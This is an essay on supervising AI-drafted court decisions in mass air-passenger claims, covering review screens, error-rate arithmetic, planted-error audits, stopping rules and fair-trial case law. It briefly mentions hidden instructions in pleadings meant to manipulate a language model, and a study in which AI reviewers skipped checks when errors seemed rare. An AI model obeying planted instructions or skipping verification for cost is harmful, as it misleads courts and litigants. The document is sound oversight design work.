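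This power has little practical effect if nobody counts the extra work that a rejection causes. A judge who rejects the draft in the Greek case may need another twenty minutes to write the judgment. The court's workload figures should then treat the file as an ordinary contested case, because otherwise every rejection puts the judge further behind.

Reviewers also need training on the particular system. CEPEJ wants judges to know where a model tends to fail, and warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by the system's apparent accuracy stops consulting the original sources. An afternoon spent reviewing twenty of the court's own closed files, some with a planted error, would probably be more useful than a lecture. Each reviewer could then see privately which errors they had missed.

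Output targets can undo all of this. The court presidents insist that a system must not determine how fast or how carefully its users work. In England and Wales, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced an earlier version on 8 October 2025. The announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), stresses that judges are personally responsible for all material produced in their name. If a court also sets a quota of twenty files an hour, its judges must answer for texts they had no time to read. The court does need a figure for planning, but it should get one by timing thorough reviews rather than from the supplier's brochure.

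The last step before launch is a silent run. The software prepares a result for every new file in the class, while judges decide the same files as usual without seeing its output. The court then compares the results, and where they differ, a second judge has to establish which is right, because the first judge may have made the mistake. Cologne receives about 2,100 passenger suits a month, so it could collect enough files for a reliable comparison within weeks. A longer run would still be wise, because flights from a calm October would include few delays caused by summer thunderstorms.

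A silent run measures only the software. To find out what judges do with its proposals, the court has to choose at random which files judges receive with a proposal and which without. CEPEJ recommends such comparisons in the second of three phases. Courts would begin with administrative tasks and then move on to support with routine documents. Proposed drafts would come only at the very end of the third phase, for highly standardised procedures, after positive evaluations, separate approval and a plan for switching back. The pilot in Erding aims at draft judgments from the start, although CEPEJ would leave them until last.

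### From opening the file to signing

Suppose the airline in the Greek case has filed only its sentence about air traffic control, and the software has prepared a decision for 400 euros. The review could proceed as follows.

1. The screen opens with the statement of claim, the airline's letter and a list of all attachments. It does not yet show a result.
2. The program sets the parties' accounts of each disputed fact side by side, in their own words.
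3. Every finding has a link to its source. Clicking on "220 minutes" opens the flight record at the arrival time. If the program has no source for a fact, it leaves the field empty.
4. The program flags anything doubtful, such as two conflicting arrival times, an attachment it could not open or a sentence that does not occur in the claims company's template.
5. The judge answers the contested question in a field on the screen: has the airline named an event behind the restriction and filed evidence of it?
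6. The judge asks for the proposed result, and the program shows it with its reasons.
7. The judge adopts, changes or rejects the proposal. All three take the same number of clicks, and after a rejection the program offers the standard paragraphs for the opposite result.

The answer in step 5 is compatible with the rule that judges need not justify departing from a proposal. The judge records a view of the case, not of the software, whether or not the proposal turns out to match it.

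Reviewers may assume that a file without flags is correct. The screen should therefore show what the program checked, for example "no conflict between the arrival times in the file", instead of a green tick.

In Spain, step 6 follows from the rule that software may draft only when the judge wants it to. The Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) applies this rule to AI drafts and requires judges to review them personally, completely and critically. CEPEJ seems to prefer the opposite, since it thinks procedural law should determine a system's use in advance and judges should not have to activate it themselves. A court can largely satisfy both by letting the software prepare facts and links automatically but provide the result only when the judge asks for it.

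A well-designed interface does not guarantee accurate review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. When participants were shown a long display of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

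### Result first or own view first

Many systems would show the proposed result as soon as the judge opens the file. This is faster, because the judge can read the file with the result in mind and look for whatever contradicts it, but it also exposes the judge to the anchoring seen in experiments. The court presidents describe the related default effect, the tendency to keep a preset option even when changing it would take little effort. They think it affects even users who distrust the system. If so, telling judges to be sceptical will not solve the problem, though showing them the file before the proposed result might.

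A simple calculation suggests how much the order could matter. Suppose judges working alone get 4 percent of claims wrong and the software gets 3 percent wrong, in a class where each claim either succeeds or fails. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 12 of 10,000 files. They disagree in 676, and the judge knows that these deserve a second look, though some errors will remain after it.

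The errors will probably not be independent, however. An ambiguous letter from the airline can mislead both the judge and the software. If half of the software's 300 errors arise this way, the judge and the software will agree on 150 wrong results, and nobody will examine them again. Forming a view first therefore protects the judge only against mistakes that he or she would not have made alone.

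In Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano's *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the Spanish judge Andrés Montalbán Losada fears that judges will still sign their rulings but gradually lose intellectual authorship of them, because a technical system selects the sources and ranks the arguments. That can happen before any result appears on the screen. In step 2 above, for example, the program has already determined which facts count as disputed. This is one reason to put the original documents on the first screen and the program's summary on a later one.

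Requiring judges to form a view before seeing the draft also has drawbacks. They have to read every file, which uses up some of the time the software was meant to save, and a judge who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it against a correct draft. For an unanswered claim, where the reviewer compares a few fields with linked documents, showing the result first is acceptable. If the file contains a point that someone has to evaluate, the judge should form a view first. A court that doubts this can randomly assign files to the two kinds of screen and compare the error rates.

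### Twenty minutes or three

Reviewing Cologne's 12,562 passenger suits from the first half of 2026 would take about 4,190 hours at 20 minutes each, or about 630 hours at three minutes each. If a judge has 800 hours for casework in six months, the court would need a little over five judges for the longer review and about four fifths of one judge's time for the shorter.

The table gives a plausible division of the time.

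| Task | Review in 20 minutes | Review in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and any assignment | Reads both (4 min) | Checks the name and flight number (30 sec) |
| Airline's answer and exhibits | Reads everything (8 min) | Checks whether there is an answer (30 sec) |
| Arrival time and distance | Compares them with the records (2 min) | Opens the flight record (1 min) |
| Contested point | Forms and records a view (3 min) | No time |
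| Text of the judgment | Corrects the reasons (3 min) | Glances at the result and the sum (1 min) |

Three minutes can be enough to review an unanswered claim about a single flight if the links work, but a contested claim takes longer because reading the airline's exhibits alone takes more than three minutes. A ministry that promises to cut the work from 4,190 hours to 630 would therefore leave judges too little time to read the defence.

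It makes more sense to vary the review time by file. If 40 percent of the Cologne files needed 20 minutes each and the rest three, the total would be about 2,050 hours, roughly half of what a full review of every file would take. The saving depends far more on the share of files that need the longer review than on the speed of the software. The 40 percent is an assumption, and the silent run would supply the real figure.

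### Ten thousand proposed decisions

Suppose the software drafts 10,000 decisions and 3 percent of them, or 300, are wrong. If reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors, they correct 120 decisions and the court issues the other 180. At 400 euros per claim, 72,000 euros end up with the wrong party. Reviewing all 10,000 drafts at three minutes each takes 500 hours, or just over four hours per error caught.

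Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly overturn 1 percent of the 9,700 correct proposals, they add 97 wrong decisions. The court would then have spent 500 hours to reduce wrong decisions from 300 to 277.

The court could halve the 180 uncorrected errors by cutting the software's error rate to 1.5 percent or by raising the share of errors that reviewers catch to 70 percent. But these two rates are linked. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that organisations use AI systems only if they are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors very hard to detect. If more accurate software lowered the catch rate to 20 percent, the court would issue 120 wrong decisions instead of 90.

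A low error rate may also persuade reviewers that checking is not worth their time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers instead of people. Each draft contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. Looking up one figure took three minutes, and missing an error meant losing ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it saved time only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. Almost every reviewer checked either all the figures or none, switching from none to all near that error rate.

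Human judges may well behave differently, but they have the same incentive. At a 3 percent error rate and these prices, a reviewer who cared only about total cost would not check everything. A court should therefore require certain checks whatever the error rate. Even a few can help, since the AI reviewers found about a third of the planted errors with a single lookup, twice as many as they would have found by choosing a figure at random. In passenger claims, the arrival time would be a good first check.

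### What the override rate hides

The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject, is the easiest measure to collect. It is also the easiest to misread. If p is the share of wrong proposals, c the share of those that reviewers catch and f the share of correct proposals that they overturn, the override rate is:

O = pc + (1 − p)f

Very different systems can produce the same rate.

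| Wrong proposals (p) | Errors caught (c) | Correct proposals overturned (f) | Override rate (O) | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 0% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 40% | 0% | 1.2% | 180 |
| 10% | 99% | 0% | 9.9% | 10 |
| 3% | 40% | 9% | 9.9% | Up to 1,053 |

The rate at which reviewers overturn the software's results can be low because the software is excellent or because reviewers are not reading the files, and high because careful judges are correcting a poor program or because they are overturning results that were right. A court should never set a target for this rate, because reviewers can meet it by changing a few files that needed no change.

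The rate at which judges overturn proposals is still worth recording, because changes in it can point to problems. If it halves in the month after management asks for faster work, judges are probably checking less carefully. If one judge overturns 6 percent of randomly assigned proposals and colleagues overturn 1 percent, the court should find out why, without assuming that the colleagues are right. It should count changes to the result separately from changes to the wording, since some judges rewrite every text they sign.

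The time spent on each file has a similar weakness. A judge who approves a contested judgment after twenty seconds has not reviewed it, but twenty minutes with the file open doesn't prove a review either, because the judge may have been on the telephone for part of that time. Logging whether the reviewer opened the airline's exhibits is more informative. Such logs also monitor the judges, and in Germany the staff and judges' councils normally have a say when a court introduces new technology. The court should agree with these councils to use individual figures for training and not for appraisals.

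*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record for AI companies that courts could adopt with few changes. For each output, it would show whether and how a person reviewed it, how far AI assisted the review, what defects were found, how serious they were and when someone found them. In a court, the time of discovery matters most, because supervision has failed if an airline's lawyer finds an error after the judgment goes out, even if the reviewer would have succeeded by finding the same error beforehand.

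### Planted errors and second decisions

To estimate how many errors reviewers catch, the court has to know where some of the errors are. It can copy closed cases, plant one error in each proposed decision and mix the copies into the reviewers' normal work. The planted errors should resemble the real ones found in the silent run. They might include a UTC arrival time that the program treats as Greek local time, another passenger's booking, a missing exhibit or a draft that relies on an overruled judgment. The system must block these files from being sent. Reviewers should know that such files exist, but not which ones.

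If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 30 to 50 percent. The court can use this rate to estimate how many errors they missed in the real files. If they corrected 120 real errors, there were about 300 in total, and they missed about 180. The confidence interval puts the number missed between roughly 120 and 280.

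This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the court will overestimate the share of real errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers actually catch 20 percent, the same 120 corrections would imply 480 missed errors. Planting many more errors would narrow the interval but might make reviewers unusually alert, so 100 among 10,000 files is a reasonable compromise.

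Another method is to have a second judge decide the same file from the beginning, without seeing the proposal or the first judge's decision. A third judge examines the cases in which the two decisions differ. The test is double-blind if the first judge also does not know which files will get a second decision.

Disagreement alone does not prove an error. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI decisions, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions from a hospital experiment. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was only 0.28 on whether a decision contained any error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable.

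Judges should agree much more often than the clinical annotators did on whether a flight was 220 minutes late, but they might agree only slightly more often on whether the airline took "all reasonable measures". Where judges often disagree, the court needs to discuss the legal standard before it concludes that the software is at fault.

### What a clean sample proves

An audit sample consists of randomly chosen cases that a judge decides again from the file. It should include proposals that reviewers adopted unchanged, because the errors they missed are among these. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* describes a practical way to draw the sample. The court sorts the files, picks a random starting point and takes files at a fixed interval, such as every thirty-third if it wants 300 out of 10,000. If it sorts them by flight, it will rarely draw two passengers from the same flight.

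If the auditors find no errors in 300 files, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most 0.99 percent, which still allows for up to 99 wrong decisions among 10,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct files is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 0.99 percent limit. Dividing three by the number of files gives approximately the same limit.

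The limit rises quickly once errors appear.

| Wrong decisions found among 300 | Upper limit for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

In the run with 180 uncorrected errors, the error rate was 1.8 percent. An audit sample of 300 would contain five or six errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.4 percent.

This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only 80 percent, a sample of 300 files in which they find no errors gives an upper limit of about 1.2 percent for the error rate. If an auditor misreads the law in the same way as the program's rules misstate it, the auditor will miss the resulting errors, however many files the court draws.

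Small groups of claims need their own samples. If a tenth of the claims involve connecting flights, the 300 files will include about 30 of these, and finding no errors in those 30 only shows that their error rate is below roughly 10 percent. A court worried about connecting flights should also draw 300 of those claims, and weight the results when it calculates the overall error rate.

### After a new ruling

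On 8 October 2026, many proposals that relied on an air traffic control restriction became unreliable within a few hours. A court using such software would have needed to know that morning who could stop those proposals.

That person should be a judge, or a small group of judges, whom the court has named in advance. They read the ruling, decide which questions in the decision tree it affects and tell the programmers what to change. The supplier should not make these decisions, because they involve interpreting the law. Giving the task to a ministry also raises concerns. The court presidents see a tension between supervision by the executive and the separation of powers, and recommend supervisory bodies within the judiciary. In Spain, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial is responsible for auditing and quality-checking the AI systems that the justice administrations give to judges. A central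 group may change what the software proposes, but each judge remains free to read the ruling differently.

The hold should cover every pending file that depends on the affected question, including decisions that a judge has adopted but the court has not sent out. Cologne receives about 970 passenger suits in two weeks. If airlines blamed air traffic control in a fifth of them, a two-week hold would affect about 190 new files, plus older ones still pending. Unanswered claims could continue. Correcting judgments already sent out requires an appeal or another way of reopening the case.

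Programmers then change the rule and test it on old files, including some that should now produce a different result. They also test files whose results should stay the same, because a new condition for air traffic control might accidentally affect baggage delays. If a language model writes the reasons, the court also has to remove the old ruling from the collection the model draws on and check that new drafts no longer rely on it. Each decision should record the software version and legal rule applied.

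The first files after an update should be checked more closely. If the update has introduced an error into 5 percent of the proposals it affects, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one faulty proposal. Sixty thorough checks take about 20 hours, which a large court can manage within a few days.

The same procedure should apply when the supplier changes the model, even if the law has not changed. The court presidents note that small changes to a model can have large effects. They want tests in a protected environment and documented checks later, and they want the model adjusted or shut down if its performance deteriorates. The contract should therefore prohibit the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

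CEPEJ advises courts to remain able to return to their previous systems if generative AI brings no objective improvement. After a new ruling, however, the previous version of the program may still contain the overruled law. In that case, the only safe fallback is for judges to decide cases without the program, so the court needs enough judges who still do this regularly.

### When the system has to stop

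A court should decide what will stop the system before it launches it, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the results.

| Event | What stops | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling or law changes the answer to a question | Every proposal that depends on the question | The responsible judges approve the tested change |
| A wrong fact affects a whole flight | Proposals for that flight | A judge has checked the flight data |
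| A pleading contains hidden instructions to the software | Proposals in files from the same sender | Staff have examined the sender's other documents |
| The audit finds too many errors | All proposals in that class of claims | The program passes another silent run |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | New proposals for those reviewers | The court has reduced the workload or changed the screen |

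Hidden instructions are a risk peculiar to language models. CEPEJ warns of invisible text placed in documents to manipulate the analysis. A claims company that files thousands of similar pleadings could spread such text quickly, either deliberately or by copying a bad template.

The court must define "too many errors" as a number, and choosing that number involves deciding who bears the burden of doubt. Suppose the court accepts at most 2 percent wrong decisions. If it lets the system continue only when a sample of 300 decisions shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 2 percent, the sample can contain at most one error. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 percent would fail this test about four times in five.

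With a sample of 1,000 files, the court could tolerate up to 12 errors, and the same good system would pass about four times in five. That audit would take 333 hours at 20 minutes per file. The court could instead stop the system only when the sample proves that the error rate is above 2 percent, but then a bad system could run for months while the evidence accumulates. The stricter rule is better for a new system, and a court can relax it once the system has passed several audits.

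People at different levels need different powers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that assesses job applicants. Staff who handle individual cases may ignore the system's assessment and decide for themselves. People who monitor the whole system may warn the others and stop it, and a compliance team may also propose repairs. In a court, waiting for the monitoring team would be too slow when a flight record is plainly wrong, so any reviewer should be able to hold all proposals for that flight. An unnecessary hold delays cases by a few days, which is less harmful than the 150 wrong judgments that a missed error can produce.

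The court presidents propose another stopping rule. If a system has a known defect and its users have no manageable way to correct the results in individual cases, the court should, when in doubt, suspend the system until the defect is fixed. This rules out the common compromise of emailing everyone about the error while the software keeps producing it.

### Reviewing every case or a sample

Checking 300 of 10,000 decisions thoroughly, at 20 minutes each, takes 100 hours. That is a fifth of the time needed to review all 10,000 for three minutes each. But if 3 percent of all the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain only about nine of the 300 errors. The passengers or airlines affected by the other errors gain nothing from the audit unless it leads to a wider correction.

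How well checking a sample works depends on the kind of error. A sample of 300 files has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 1 percent of files, but only a 26 percent chance if the fault affects one file in a thousand. If a rule-based program uses the wrong time zone, one such case is enough to find and correct all the others. Scattered misreadings by a language model are harder to correct, because finding one does not show where the others are.

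Courts that review only the files the software flags as doubtful may miss errors that they would catch by also reviewing some unflagged files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared these two approaches in a simulation of US food benefits. When the AI detected every error that the simulation treated as detectable, 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 did so by also reviewing some unflagged ones. When the AI detected fewer errors, the figures were 17 and 25.

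One weakness of the combined approach was that nobody rechecked a flagged case after a reviewer had dealt with it, so unsuccessful corrections remained in place. An audit sample should therefore include flagged files that a reviewer has already handled, as well as files that had no flags. These results come from a simulation of benefit payments, but a court that checks only the files its program flags would have the same weakness.

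Checking a sample of files can be enough when software calculates distances, finds duplicates or transfers addresses and a person still decides the case. It can also be enough for an authority's automated decisions if a statute permits them, the sums are small, the authority can reverse its mistakes and errors tend to follow patterns. If a sample reveals a fault in these decisions, the authority must find everyone affected as well as correct the sampled files.

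Case-by-case review is necessary when the law reserves the decision for a judge, when someone has to evaluate evidence, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. German and Spanish courts therefore cannot replace it with sampling, but they need sampling to check whether cases are actually being reviewed. For Cologne, an audit of 300 files would add 100 hours to the 2,050 hours of mixed review, or about 5 percent.

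## Protecting the hearing, the reasons and equality between the parties

A judgment can pass an audit of its result and still be unfair. Suppose the software in the Greek case takes the arrival time from a flight database, the judge adopts the software's draft, and the award of 400 euros is correct. If the airline never saw the database entry and had no chance to comment on it, the court may have violated the airline's right to a fair trial.

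### What Articles 6 and 47 require

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies whenever a court determines someone's civil rights and obligations, which include a passenger's right to compensation. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains nearly the same guarantees and expressly adds legal advice, representation and legal aid. It applies where national courts apply EU law, as they do in every claim under the passenger regulation. Like other companies, airlines and claims companies can rely on both articles, but not on the GDPR's protection against automated decisions.

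| Element | What it means for a supervised system |
|---|---|
| Independent tribunal established by law | The judge whom the law assigns to the case decides it, and neither the ministry nor the supplier can steer the result |
| Chance to answer the other side | Both parties see everything that may influence the decision, including data the software has fetched |
| Hearing | A party can ask for one, and a judge considers the request |
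| Reasons | The judgment answers the arguments that could change the result |
| Reasonable time | The court does not let the file wait for years, with or without software |

An authority can leave some of these protections to a later court with full jurisdiction, but a court has to provide them all itself. It must do so "in each individual case", a phrase that legalblog.ie's *Civil Fair Procedures* traces to the 1993 judgment *Dombo Beheer v. the Netherlands*. If a court treats 50 of 10,000 parties unfairly, it violates the rights of those 50 even if it treats the rest fairly.

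The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a case was heard within a reasonable time by looking at its complexity, the conduct of the parties and the authorities, and what is at stake. It sets no fixed number of months. A permanent backlog is a poor excuse for delay, because states have to organise their courts to cope with their caseload. This duty is a good argument for using software, but not for dropping the other guarantees.

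Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes a strict view of the first element, reading the right to an independent tribunal as a right to a human judge. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025) notes that some states already use or are considering automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints. She argues that people with small claims should not have to give up a human judge, since some of them depend heavily on the money. Article 6 does not mention human judges, and the Strasbourg court does not appear to have ruled on a judge's use of AI, but her reading is the safer one for a court to follow.

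### When a court can decide on paper

Most passenger claims need no oral hearing, but a court that refuses one has to explain why. In *Pönkä v. Estonia* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Estonia because an Estonian court had refused a hearing without explaining why. Markus Pönkä had killed a man in a rented flat, and the owner sued him for about 1,800 euros for damage and unpaid bills. Pönkä, by then in prison in Finland, replied that the police had caused some of the damage and that he had acted in self-defence. He asked for a hearing and named two witnesses.

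Fifteen months later the Estonian court decided to continue the case in writing. It cited a rule that allowed this for small claims when a party had difficulty attending because of distance or for "another good reason", but did not explain why the rule applied to him. It then ordered him to pay 1,428 euros. The appeal court held that written submissions were enough for him to be heard.

The Strasbourg judges found a violation by five votes to two. They accepted that a written procedure for small claims can make justice cheaper and faster, and that a court may refuse a hearing. But Pönkä had raised questions of fact, and the Estonian court had neither explained its refusal nor considered alternatives such as a video link. Estonia had to pay him 3,300 euros in compensation and costs, more than twice what he owed the owner. The two dissenting judges thought he could work out the reason for the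 refusal himself, because he obviously wanted to reopen his murder conviction. That is a fair point about Pönkä, but relying on it would be risky in a system that sends the same refusal to thousands of people.

The European Court of Human Rights reached the same conclusion in *Mirovni Inštitut v. Slovenia* (2018), where a research institute challenged the award of public funding and the national courts ignored its request for a hearing.

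Whether a court needs to hold a hearing depends on the kind of question it has to decide. A written procedure is acceptable if the dispute is purely legal or highly technical, or if the judge can resolve it properly from the file and the parties' written comments. A court may decide nearly all its passenger claims this way, since how often it does so is irrelevant. In the Greek case, the court needs no testimony to establish that 220 minutes is more than three hours. But if the passenger writes that gate staff blamed a missing pilot, while the airline blames air traffic control, the judge may have to hear her, and perhaps her travelling companion, to decide whom to believe.

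Germany's online procedure follows this approach. Under the Act the Bundestag passed in November 2025, the court can decide suitable cases without a hearing. It schedules a hearing if it needs one to take evidence, if a party should speak in person, if a settlement seems possible, or if either party asks for one.

For requests for a hearing, the Act refers to the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers cross-border disputes. The judge may refuse a request if a hearing is unnecessary for fair proceedings, but must give the reasons in writing. The party can challenge the refusal only together with the judgment. The EU rule originally allowed refusal only if a hearing was "obviously" unnecessary, but the current version omits that word. In Germany's ordinary procedure for the smallest claims, by contrast, the court must hold a hearing if a party asks for one. A passenger who chooses the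 online procedure therefore gives up a little protection, and this should be stated on the form.

Software can easily reproduce Estonia's mistake by inserting a standard paragraph stating that "a hearing is not necessary in the circumstances of this case", which would fit any file and does not explain the refusal. A proper refusal identifies the disputed point and the evidence. For example, it might say that both parties accept the arrival time, that the only open question is whether the slot message proves a restriction, and that the message is in the file. The program can supply a template for the paragraph, but a judge should write the reasons specific to the case.

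### The argument that has no text module

Article 6 requires courts to reply specifically and expressly to any argument that could decide the case, though not to everything the parties write. Peluso Lopes explains this with the 1994 judgment *Ruiz Torija v. Spain*, in which a landlord had sued to end a lease and the tenant objected that the suit came too late. The appeal court ruled for the landlord without mentioning the objection. The tenant should have won if he was right about the deadline, but nobody could tell from the judgment whether the court had rejected his argument or overlooked it.

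A draft built from text modules can fail in the same way. Suppose the airline in the Greek case blames air traffic control for eight pages and adds on the ninth that the passenger signed a settlement and accepted 300 euros. The program detects the first defence, inserts the paragraphs rejecting it and drafts an award of 400 euros. It has no field for the settlement, so the draft omits it, and checking the sources linked in the draft will not reveal the omission. If 2 percent of 10,000 files contain such an argument and the software overlooks a quarter of them, the drafts will omit an argument made by 50 parties.

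The program should list each party's arguments separately from the draft and show which paragraph of the draft answers each one. If no paragraph answers an argument, it stays marked as open, and the judge decides whether it matters. The list can be incomplete, so the parties should see it before the decision. An airline's lawyer, for example, would quickly notice if it left out a settlement.

A request to refer a question to the Court of Justice should have its own entry. SUD.UA's *If a national court refuses to refer to the EU Court* reports on *Gondert v. Germany*, in which the Strasbourg court concluded that a national court may violate Article 6 if it gives no reasoned answer to a clear request of this kind. The October 2026 ruling on air traffic control began with a question from a national court, and lawyers will probably ask for more references once the reformed regulation applies.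 Such requests matter particularly in small claims, because a court whose judgment nobody can appeal normally must refer open questions of EU law.

The problem mostly disappears for unanswered claims. A German default judgment needs no written reasons, so the software has no argument to miss, provided the airline really hasn't replied.

#### Reasons written after the result

Judges often decide a case before they start writing their reasons, but writing can still change their minds. A judge who intends to award 400 euros for a 220-minute delay may discover, while setting out its causes, that a storm accounts for 190 minutes, leaving only 30 that count towards compensation. Peluso Lopes describes this as a form of self-discipline, since people who have to justify a decision adjust it to fit the justification.

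This check is missing if the judge adopts a result and a language model then writes the reasons. The model can usually write a convincing text for either side. A court can test this by asking the model to justify the opposite result on the same file. If both versions read equally well, the quality of the text is not evidence that the result is right. The judge should therefore write down at least the decisive finding, for example that the airline has named no event that caused the restriction, and let the software draft the rest.

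According to Satterthwaite, UNESCO also warns that judges who get used to accepting a system's results may start giving reasons only when they depart from them. A German judge does not have to justify such a departure, but still has to give the parties reasons for the judgment itself.

In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, exempted an autistic child from fees for treatment and quoted answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the program. But the court also required judges to be open about such use and to verify what the software produces. On this reasoning, reviewers who see the proposed result before deciding are in a weaker position than the judge in Cartagena.

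### Material the parties have not seen

Software makes it easy to add facts that neither party has mentioned. A program that receives a flight number might retrieve the weather at the airport, the arrival times of other flights and everything the airline has filed in earlier cases. The parties have a right to know about any of this material that may influence the judge. Peluso Lopes cites *Krčmář v. the Czech Republic* (2000) for the standard that parties need a proper opportunity, with enough time, to see the evidence and to dispute its existence, contents and authenticity. In that case the Czech Constitutional Court had gathered documents itself and had not shown them to the applicants.

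The online procedure lets the judge retrieve information from generally accessible sources, including obvious facts that nobody has raised, but sensibly requires the judge to name the source and disclose the result in a way the parties can follow. The parties must also be able to comment on evidence that witnesses or experts give by telephone or in writing. In the Greek case, a note such as "Arrival 17:40 local time according to the airport's flight record, see attachment" would be enough disclosure.

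A language model's general knowledge is harder to disclose because there is no source to attach. In June 2024 a Dutch judge in Gelderland had to estimate the damage after a neighbour's building work put solar panels in the shade. The judge stated in the judgment that ChatGPT had helped to estimate the panels' lifespan at 25 to 30 years. Dutch lawyers criticised the method, partly because the parties apparently had no chance to comment on it first, though the figure may well have been reasonable. A court that needs such a figure should put it to the parties with a source they can check, or ask an expert.

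Material from other files needs the same treatment. If an airline blames congestion in one case and a thunderstorm in another about the same flight, the judge may want to use the contradiction. The court can send both parties the relevant passage, without the other passenger's personal data, and ask the airline to explain. There may be a good explanation, since a thunderstorm can cause congestion. The judge must not use an undisclosed contradiction, and the software should not lower its assessment of the airline's defence because of one.

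#### Why a small effect does not excuse secrecy

In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court had sent its comments on an appeal to the Swiss Federal Court, which did not pass them on to the applicant. The Strasbourg court found a violation and considered it of little importance whether the comments had influenced the judgment. It also did not accept saving time as a justification. It held that people's trust in the courts depends partly on knowing that they could comment on every document in the file.

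American law gives courts more room to weigh the benefits of a procedural safeguard against its cost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. It weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. It concluded that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough.

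This resembles the earlier formula for the loss per claim, under which a court should stop reading passengers' replies if reading them costs more than the errors it prevents. The *Mathews* test could support the same conclusion, though a US court would still insist on notice and some opportunity to be heard. Under *Nideröst-Huber*, a European court cannot exclude a reply on grounds of cost. But the European Court of Human Rights does accept cost as a reason for adopting a written small-claims procedure.

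In the American case *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after a program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk. He objected that the company behind it kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this objection, partly because he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and because the score was not the decisive factor. As Peluso Lopes points out, checking the input does not reveal how the program weighs it, and nobody can establish how far a score influenced a judge. The input and the public rule are enough to check a result about a flight delay, but not a program's rating of an airline's measures as "probably sufficient".

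### Software supplied by the ministry

In Germany, the federal justice ministry develops the online procedure's input forms and communication platform, and the states may add their own. The court can order the parties to set out their arguments side by side in these systems. Whoever designs the fields therefore influences which arguments are easy to make, because an unusual defence is harder to present if no field fits it.

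The European Court of Human Rights' criteria for independence include how judges are appointed and keep their posts, how they are protected against outside pressure, and whether the court appears independent. A ministry can host the server without threatening any of this, but it comes much closer to doing so if it can change the wording of a standard paragraph on extraordinary circumstances without asking a judge. The state usually has no stake in passenger claims, but Germany bought a fifth of Lufthansa's shares in 2020 and sold the last of them only in September 2022. A passenger who sued the airline during that period would have had reason to ask whether the government had written the standard paragraphs used in the decision.

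Private suppliers raise the same issue. Peluso Lopes gives the example of a company that builds a precedent search tool and leaves out a line of cases that goes against its interests. The judge would have no way of noticing the omission. According to Satterthwaite, courts in China use AI tools that monitor judges' decisions and reward conformity with the model's output. No German ministry has proposed anything like this, but a dashboard showing each judge's departures from the software's output could have a similar effect if superiors could see it.

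The requirement of a tribunal "established by law" also covers how courts assign cases to judges. Poland uses a program to assign cases at random. In a single draw, it gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none. A Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice about this system in February 2025 (C-159/25), amid concerns that the source code was not public and that errors or manipulation would be hard to detect. A program that sorts passenger claims into "simple" and "contested" may also determine who decides them if different judges handle the two groups. In that case, the court should fix the sorting criteria in advance and publish them.

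Satterthwaite wants judges to decide whether their courts use AI and which tools. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) prefer open-source software where it is equally suitable, and warn against depending on one supplier. The ministry could run the system, and the judges responsible for changing it after a new ruling could also approve every field and standard paragraph.

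### Airlines, claims companies and passengers

Few people go to court alone. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, an opinion on the online procedure, the president of the Ingolstadt regional court reports that companies brought 68 percent of the suits in Germany's local courts in 2019 (Mielke, 2025). Lawyers file 90 percent of local court suits. In 2024 the courts received more than 130,000 air passenger cases, most of them through consumer portals.

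These portals typically keep 30 to 35 percent of the compensation but charge nothing if the passenger loses. A passenger who wins a 400-euro claim through a portal therefore receives about 270 euros. Suppose that suing alone and losing would cost her 250 euros, including the 80-euro court fee. Suing alone would then leave her better off on average only if her chance of winning were above about 66 percent. A portal with thousands of cases can estimate that chance more easily than she can.

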